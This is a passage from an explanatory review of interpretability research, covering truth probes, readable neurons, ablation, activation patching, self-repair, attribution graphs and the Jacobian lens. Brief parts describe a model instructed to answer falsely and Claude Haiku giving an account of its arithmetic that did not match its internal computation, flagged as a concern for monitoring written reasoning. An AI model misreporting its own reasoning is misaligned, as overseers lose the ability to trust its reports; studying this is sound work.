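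In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe that reads whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer questions about factual statements incorrectly. They used an SAE to list the 100 latents that matched the probe's direction most closely and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists shared only 12 latents. Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the difference was smaller, at about 12% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe's direction therefore included something the model used, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify it.

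This doesn't matter for some purposes. A company that wants to flag harmful requests needs only a reliable signal, and Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes could provide one with little computation. The main danger then is that the probe has learned an accidental cue, like the brackets in their data, and will fail when the cue is missing.

A probe detects the concept in the researcher's labels, which may differ from the concept the network uses. This difference matters much more when the aim is to understand the network. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, a commenter imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always agrees with the researchers' idea of harmful intent. A probe trained on the researchers' labels might find harmful intent, but predicting what the model will do where the two concepts differ would require knowing about schmarmful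 intent.

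## Are individual neurons easier to understand than was thought?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and linear probes to learn directions from data, but it is often unclear whether the network uses those directions. There is less doubt about neurons, because the network computes each neuron's output and passes it to later layers. Researchers turned away from neurons because most neurons seemed to have no coherent meaning. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are much easier to understand than they had seemed.

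### The evidence against neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues discussed it in *Zoom In* (2020), which also described the original example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature among neurons with other functions so that later neurons could retrieve it.

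Neurons in language models seemed harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. A rater scored neurons from the paper's one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. The same year, researchers at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

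A low score alone doesn't show whether a neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things or the rater had poor tools for examining it.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project, now blames the difficulty mostly on the tools and some flaws in InceptionV1's design. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and his colleagues misread their best-known examples.

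Researchers had relied on *feature visualisation*, which starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The result is supposed to show what the neuron detects. According to a Chinese press account, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao (高), 2026), the procedure took shortcuts to raise the activation. InceptionV1's training set had so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images, and researchers who saw them concluded that the neuron detected animals.

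Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure so that its images activated the network as real photographs do. They also looked for what suppressed neuron 4e:55 most. The neuron activated for V-shaped outlines, including those of a fox's pointed face, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

"V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers the flames and the fireboat, which nobody would have expected from the old label. But it is very broad, since most photographs probably contain a V somewhere. The round shapes help test it, because a strong response to them would be evidence against the description.

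The dog neurons have been reinterpreted in a similar way. Gao reports that they detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which is true of many dogs in photographs and of a car seen from the front, and that their signal then feeds into separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car. This is a serious problem for the old interpretation, because storing the car there would be useless if no later neuron retrieved it. He doesn't know of any other published circuit of this kind. The toy models of superposition never depended on this example, but it had persuaded many people, including Cammarata, that real networks work the same way.

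### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by *recursive generalisation*. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao illustrates this with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

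Superposition would explain such a neuron differently. The network would represent two features with the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked about as well, so a researcher who knew one of the features could infer almost nothing about the others. With recursive generalisation, the features are related, and knowing one gives a researcher some idea where to look for the rest.

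A person with enough imagination can connect almost any two things in a few steps. It is therefore weak evidence if someone thinks up a chain of associations after seeing which inputs activate a neuron most. Cammarata has better evidence because he watched neurons develop during training, and he writes that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

Even if the history is true, someone reading the network still has to work out whether an active neuron has detected rapeseed or broccoli. The layers that use the neuron's output also have to distinguish the two.

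### Retraining InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them understandable at every size. Small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things to share a neuron, the small versions should have been the hardest to understand.

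Gao describes a more extreme test on an early layer called 3b, which information can't bypass because it has no residual stream. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

This is good evidence that a network with too few neurons can merge related things instead of packing in unrelated ones. It is weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it. In their toy network, features shared dimensions only if they were rarely active, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. So their theory might also predict that a layer with ten neurons would keep a few broad detectors for curves.

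The clean retrained network shows that networks can be clean, which is useful to someone about to train one, but it also doesn't show that the original network is clean. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, although even the least legible neurons he could find had only come to respond to additional things that he considered reasonably related.

### Nine poles in ten

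Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Poles exist because neurons in many current language models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. Such a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate g and the up value u, and combines them:

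a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. So g mostly determines whether the neuron is on, and u determines the sign of its output. The neuron then adds a · d to the residual stream, where d is a vector that is the same for every input.

| Gate g | Up value u | Activation a | Added to the residual stream |
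|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7d |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7d |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3d |

A neuron's positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, and quite different inputs can produce them. These two signs are the neuron's poles.

Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons would. A neuron that detects Korean text at one pole and steam engines at the other counts as two poles with one main job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and some of those have two unrelated jobs.

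The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related things like these and seldom makes a legible neuron illegible.

Auditors can set this cutoff as a percentile of tokens or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron is strongly active on one token in 100,000. If an auditor looks at the top 0.1% of tokens, only one in a hundred will be about the *Titanic*, and the neuron will seem to respond to a mixture of things. If the auditor looks only at activations above half the maximum, nearly all the examples could be about the *Titanic*. Cammarata prefers something like the second method,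 because he thinks a neuron's range of activations is more informative than a fixed percentile.

Mistakes by the audit tool can have the opposite effect, making neurons look more mixed than they are. The tool attributed some unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at earlier text. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

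He included the 90% because early readers wanted at least a rough number, and he doesn't want anyone to take it too seriously. Comparing it with the 1.7% from 2023 is not a good way to measure progress, because the two studies used different models, tools and standards, and one counted neurons while the other counted poles.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed up the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its alternative MLP blocks, called experts.

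They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be about 6% less probability on the correct token in a typical prediction. The neurons they kept were different for each token, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the model could be deleted.

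The experiment measures how concentrated the computation is in the strong activations. It can't show whether those activations make sense, but it does show that someone who understood only them would understand most of what affects the model's predictions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that the number is less favourable than it looks. Tigges and colleagues had left one block alone, a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient rule, which ranked all the neurons together, needed 12%.

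Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
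| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Neurons in experts may also look cleaner because the model's router sends each expert a particular selection of tokens, so its neurons receive less varied input. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two models with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

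#### From activations to descriptions

Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes*, based on what caused them and how they affected later parts of the network. This is a better test of whether a neuron has one function than comparing the texts that activate it, because texts that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were still polysemantic.

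AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave another model a description and a passage of text and asked it whether the neuron would fire. The answers were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.

The judge's task is fairly easy when the passages that activate a neuron are mixed with random text. If a neuron responds to every mountainous American state and its description mentions only Colorado, the judge will miss some passages about Utah, but the random passages will hardly ever reveal the mistake. A description that is much too broad can also score well. The test would be harder if the judge had to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah instead of from recipes.

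High accuracy can also mislead when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge wrongly predicts that it will fire on 5% of the others. The judge would be about 95% accurate but would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

The simulation test is harder to pass because the description has to convey roughly how strongly the neuron fires and where. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they estimated was repairable. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a replacement could undo at most 0.008 of that, the description would recover about 0.006. This seems impressive for a short text, but more than a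 quarter of the repairable damage from a single neuron remains, and small errors might add up if someone replaced thousands of neurons at once.

Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore do more than summarise the examples used to write them. The experiment doesn't test whether the descriptions are complete, because a neuron's most extreme input may illustrate only one of its functions.

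In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), meaning that a circuit built from neurons needs no more units than one built from SAE latents. Anyone who prefers SAEs now has to argue that their latents are easier to understand or more faithful, and Korznikov and colleagues' experiments make that harder to argue.

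### What a neuron adds

A neuron's label usually describes what makes it fire, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what the neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by those inputs, the neuron would seem clearly polysemantic. An automatic description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

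A neuron's output is easier to study in one respect, because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector d to the residual stream. If d contained two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time it fired, and one would usually be unwanted. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

They read the vectors with the *J-lens*, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. It calculates how small changes at one layer affect the output and averages the results over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions can make this average noisy, and built a version of the lens that mostly discards them. The lens also works less well for contributions that don't correspond to a word, such as a signal that controls which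 earlier token an attention head attends to. The 1% result therefore applies only to concepts that the lens can show.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer, because a vector that means "John" in one layer usually doesn't have to be reinterpreted in the next.

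Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them, but a fact such as who wrote the fourth Gospel is unlikely to be stored in a single neuron. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can help auditors look for hidden behaviour in a model.

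### Compression in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that superposition exists even if neurons are mostly clean, but that researchers were looking for it in the wrong place. On this view, a typical transformer that makes full use of its capacity compresses features in the residual stream, not in its MLP neurons.

The stream needs compression much more, because every layer shares it. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons writing to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, and the attention layers write to the stream too. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

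Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into pieces and found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than neurons. If the neurons were doing more jobs than there are neurons, we would expect more active pieces than neurons. This is some evidence that individual neurons are easier to understand than was thought, but it depends on the method having found the right pieces.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, although people often discuss them together. A layer with two neurons could store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, making them polysemantic, but two dimensions are enough to hold two features without superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, if neurons that each respond to one feature send their outputs through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are features.

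We can't learn much about that last possibility from Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, because the layer he squeezed has no residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that compression in the stream would be enough to cause interference weights, even between perfectly chosen features. Someone could then label every neuron correctly and still be misled by the connections between them.

### From readable neurons to an understood network

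Much of the criticism of Cammarata's essay is about this gap between understanding the parts and understanding the whole. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and worried that the public would get an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also objected that Cammarata had used the word "readable" too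 loosely.

Potts's charge is less fair now than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements. Hilton's number is hard to check because nobody has a unit for how much of a network there is to understand, but it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. Olah compared neurons to the variables in a program, and an engineer who had the right name for 90% of a program's variables might still understand very little of what the program does with them.

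Cammarata accepts some of this. He has said that the good news has limits and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. They could matter a great deal. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, even if we allow a slightly higher loss. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token, and the labels don't cover the connections between the neurons or what the attention layers do.

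Errors in the labels would accumulate. If a computation passes through ten neurons in a row, and each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Computers can read the labels, and Arora and colleagues have automated some of the tracing, but doing this work faster doesn't correct wrong labels.

The groups with the most experience of this work have become less interested in explaining whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. Nanda's lukewarm reaction to the essay fits with that decision. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. Lindsey's main reason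 was that safety work needs help within the next 6 to 18 months, so the decision wasn't a judgement about whether neurons are readable.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different concern about both of Goodfire's publications. One of the original reasons for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen yet, and results on ordinary text may not help much with that. Averages over ordinary text give little weight to rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would do well in most tests, and it would be wrong when a tornado came up.

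## Why is it hard to say what caused a particular output?

A label such as "Colorado" summarises how a neuron behaves over many texts, but explaining a chatbot's wrong answer requires knowing what happened in a single run. A complete record of that run's activations shows what the network computed, but not which numbers caused the answer. In the ordinary sense, a number caused the answer if changing it would have changed the answer. To test this, an engineer has to alter the network and run it again, and the result depends on what they alter and how the rest of the network is affected.

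### The same weights, a different calculation

In the two-neuron network, the input determined which neurons were on and therefore which weights mattered. Attention goes further, because the input also determines which tokens exchange information. Each attention head computes a vector called a *query* from the current token and a vector called a *key* from every token it can draw on. The dot product of the query with a key, suitably scaled, gives that token a score s, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

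weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose an attention head can draw on two tokens, with scores of 3 and 0. It takes 95% of its information from the first and 5% from the second. On another prompt the scores might be 0 and 3, and the head would take 95% from the second. The network's parameters are the same for both prompts, but information takes a different route through them.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to rewrite a whole language model as a linear system for one input. The method holds the attention weights and other nonlinear terms at the values they had in that run, leaving only multiplication and addition. This shows exactly how much each input token contributed to the output. But each new prompt needs its own linear system, and the method doesn't explain why the attention weights had the values they did.

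### Ablation and patching

The simplest experiment is *ablation*, or switching off one part of the network. An engineer runs the model on a prompt, runs it again with one component's output replaced by something uninformative, and compares the results. The replacement could be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. Zero can be a poor choice. If a neuron's output is always between 8 and 10, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they never normally receive, and they may fail for that reason alone. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns about this.

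*Activation patching* replaces the output with one from a carefully chosen second prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, which works like this for a question about capitals:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" (the clean run) and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted run).
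3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and token, with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Researchers usually measure this with *logits*, the model's scores for possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises the difference from −4 to 2, that head has restored 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in logit difference can change them by very different amounts. With only two possible answers, moving the difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%, while moving it from 4 to 6 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%.

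The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so the parts of the model that recognise a question about capitals do the same thing in both runs. Patching them has no effect, even though they are necessary for the answer.

Engineers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether the original was necessary. They can give opposite results for the same component:

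| How parts A and B produce the answer | Corrupt only A in the clean run | Restore only A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |
| Both are needed | The answer is lost | The answer stays wrong |

When either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce an output, an engineer who only corrupts A will conclude that A plays no role, while one who only restores A may conclude that A is solely responsible for the output.

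### When another part takes over

A network can also respond to the loss of one part by relying more on another, which researchers call *self-repair*. Suppose a head M adds 3 to the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. A second head, B, reads M's output and adds

B = max(0, 2.7 − 1.8M).

| Removed | M adds | B adds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| M | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
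| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| M and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head M produces the whole margin in the normal run, but removing it reduces the margin by only 0.3. An engineer who tested the heads one at a time would therefore think that M barely mattered and B didn't matter at all. The engineer would have to remove both heads to see that the answer depends on them.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, should predict "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

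Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on each head's activation, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. They instead rank heads by how much each head's effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the example above, B's effect grows from 0 to 2.7, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0. On GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The ranking no longer found the backups when they removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result wasn't just a reaction to damage in general.

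The method works only if someone has already identified the main heads, because testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible trios, and current models are far larger.

Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in its later layers. Ablating one of these heads therefore usually had some effect, but a smaller one than the head's own contribution.

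#### Backups or counterweights?

It is odd that a model has backups at all. Nobody removes heads during normal use, so parameters that protect against their removal seem wasted, as *The Hydra Effect* points out.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed component were active all along, counteracting it. Their opposition depends on the component, so it disappears when the engineer removes it. We can model this by replacing B in the example with a head C that opposes M, where C = 1.7 − 0.9M. In the normal run, M adds 3 and C subtracts 1, for a margin of 2. Without M, C adds 1.7, so the loss is again only 0.3. The two kinds of head behave differently if the engineer halves M instead of removing it. B still adds nothing, while C moves halfway, from −1 to 0.35.

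Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later parts, which they described with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons carry no information about whether the statement is true or false, and −1 when they take their values from the opposite statement. "Own" is what the part contributes at λ = 0. A part with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range, whereas a switch like B would not produce a straight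 line.

On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. So the explanation covers much of what researchers have called self-repair, but leaves three heads unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 parts because the weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so other parts may behave differently.

The same work also shows why different kinds of ablation disagree. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a value of λ that varies from prompt to prompt, not to λ = 0, so an engineer who compares ablation results across prompts may be comparing interventions of different strengths.

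### Attribution graphs

Ablation can identify a part that matters without showing the steps between the input and the output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for drawing those steps for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

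Ameisen and colleagues first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like the transcoder in Turner and colleagues' experiment, it imitates MLP layers, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Still, a replacement model that differs from the original half the time is not a reliable guide to any particular output.

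They therefore corrected it separately for each prompt. If an MLP layer outputs 10 at some position and the transcoder gives 8, they add an *error term* of 2. They also fixed the attention weights and a rescaling step called normalisation at their values from the real run. The corrected model is then guaranteed to give exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two reach that output in the same way.

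With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is a simple product,

A = a × w,

where a is the first feature's activation and w is the virtual weight between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature with an activation of 3 has a weight of 0.4, and an error term contributes −0.2. The "say Austin" feature receives 1 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2. Drawing an arrow for each contribution gives an *attribution graph*.

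A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so people then group related features by hand.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted the new answer. They also found features near the output that lower the score of "Austin" just when it is the likely next word.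 These features resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues later described.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were all successes, and they estimated that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

#### What the graphs leave out

Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku should predict "Sally". The graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not how an attention head found the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to the fact that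 1945 was correct.

In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention weights through interactions between features and to add those interactions to the graphs. This makes the graphs more complete but also larger. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one from each of two tokens, so if 100 features are active at each token, one head has 10,000 pairs.

Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request written in scrambled letters for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder works worst on unusual text, which is often what an investigator wants explained.

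The graphs also omit inactive features, although an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, which are on by default in conversations. Features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why Haiku names a sport for Michael Jordan but declines to for the invented Michael Batkin, an investigator has to notice that a relevant feature is inactive, among the tens of millions that are inactive on any prompt. Comparing two similar prompts helps, as it does in patching.

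Finally, the transcoder may reach the right activations by a different method from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

### How Claude described its own addition

Asking a model why it gave an answer may not reveal what caused it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimated that the sum was about 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

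Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to *do* arithmetic in a separate way that nobody described to it. Haiku justified its answer instead of describing the mechanism that produced it, a distinction Hendricks and colleagues drew in their work on bird captions. This is also a concern for people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

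The graph could be wrong too, since it describes a replacement model. But the same feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in lists of journal references, where it helped Haiku predict a year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped it for a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from a sum that ends in 8, so the feature is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the transcoder. Addition is an unusually easy case, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues relied only on examples of text, they mislabelled several addition features, and nobody can run such a complete test on a feature for refusing requests.

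### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, some researchers, including Arora and colleagues, simplified circuit tracing by using neurons in place of transcoder features. Researchers at Anthropic introduced an alternative that takes less compute, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows which concepts are present at each point in a run, but not how they affect one another. Shone and Dunlap used it to read neurons' outputs.

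It improves on an older tool, the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This works well near the output but less well earlier in the network, where later layers may still have to convert a concept into a direction that the final matrix reads.

The J-lens estimates that conversion. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one token would change the final residual stream at that token and every later one. These sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

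Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Reading an activation h then takes one multiplication by Jₗ and the model's usual last step,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh)),

where W is the final matrix, norm is the usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what an activation stands for from what the model is doing with it. Suppose we slightly increase a direction for Texas on three prompts and record the change in the scores of three words:

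| Prompt | "Texas" | "Austin" | "cowboy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about state capitals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Story set on a ranch | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weather report | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The lens labels the direction "Texas" because "Texas" comes first in the average. But on the question about capitals, the direction's largest effect was on "Austin". So the lens identifies a concept that is present but doesn't measure what that concept caused in this run.

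The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

To show that what the lens reads affects the model's output, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the Soccer and Rugby directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model said "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

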